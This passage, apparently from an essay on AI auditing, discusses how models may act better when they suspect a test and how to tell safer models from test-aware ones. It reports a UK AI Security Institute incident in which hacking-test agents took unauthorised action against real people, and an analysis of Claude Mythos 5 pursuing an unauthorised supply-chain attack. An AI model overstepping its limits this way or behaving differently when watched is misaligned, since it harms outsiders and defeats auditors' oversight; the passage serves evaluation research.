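Committing to the model does not solve this problem, because the same fixed weights can produce different behaviour in tests and in real use. Fresh cases solve it if they come from real use. An auditor can easily sample real insurance claims, which contain no sign of a test. Realistic cases for testing whether a model will misuse hacking tools are much harder to find, so evaluators usually have to invent them.

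Making such a test more realistic can put outsiders at risk. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, during one of the institute's routine tests of AI agents' hacking skills. The agents had open internet access, with some safety filters disabled, and had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

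In October 2026, AISI published an analysis of why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other programs depend on). After such an incident, an auditor may want to know whether a newer model behaves better, but the answer can be ambiguous.

Suppose a newer model attacks less often in the same test but writes more often that it is being tested. The model could be safer, or it could behave better when it suspects a test. The attack rate alone cannot show which explanation is right, and they lead to different predictions about real use. Asking the model for its views would not settle this either, because it could call an attack harmful and still carry one out.

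An auditor could compare a model's behavior in runs where it mentions being tested with its behavior in runs where it does not. This comparison is imperfect because a model may detect a test without mentioning it. Some models can tell tests from real use when asked directly, even if they seldom mention the difference unprompted.

Records of real use offer better evidence. The auditor could run a private search of past conversations or completed tasks. The model handled these before the auditor chose its question, so there was no audit for it to recognise. But these records cannot show how the model would act in a dangerous situation that has not yet occurred.
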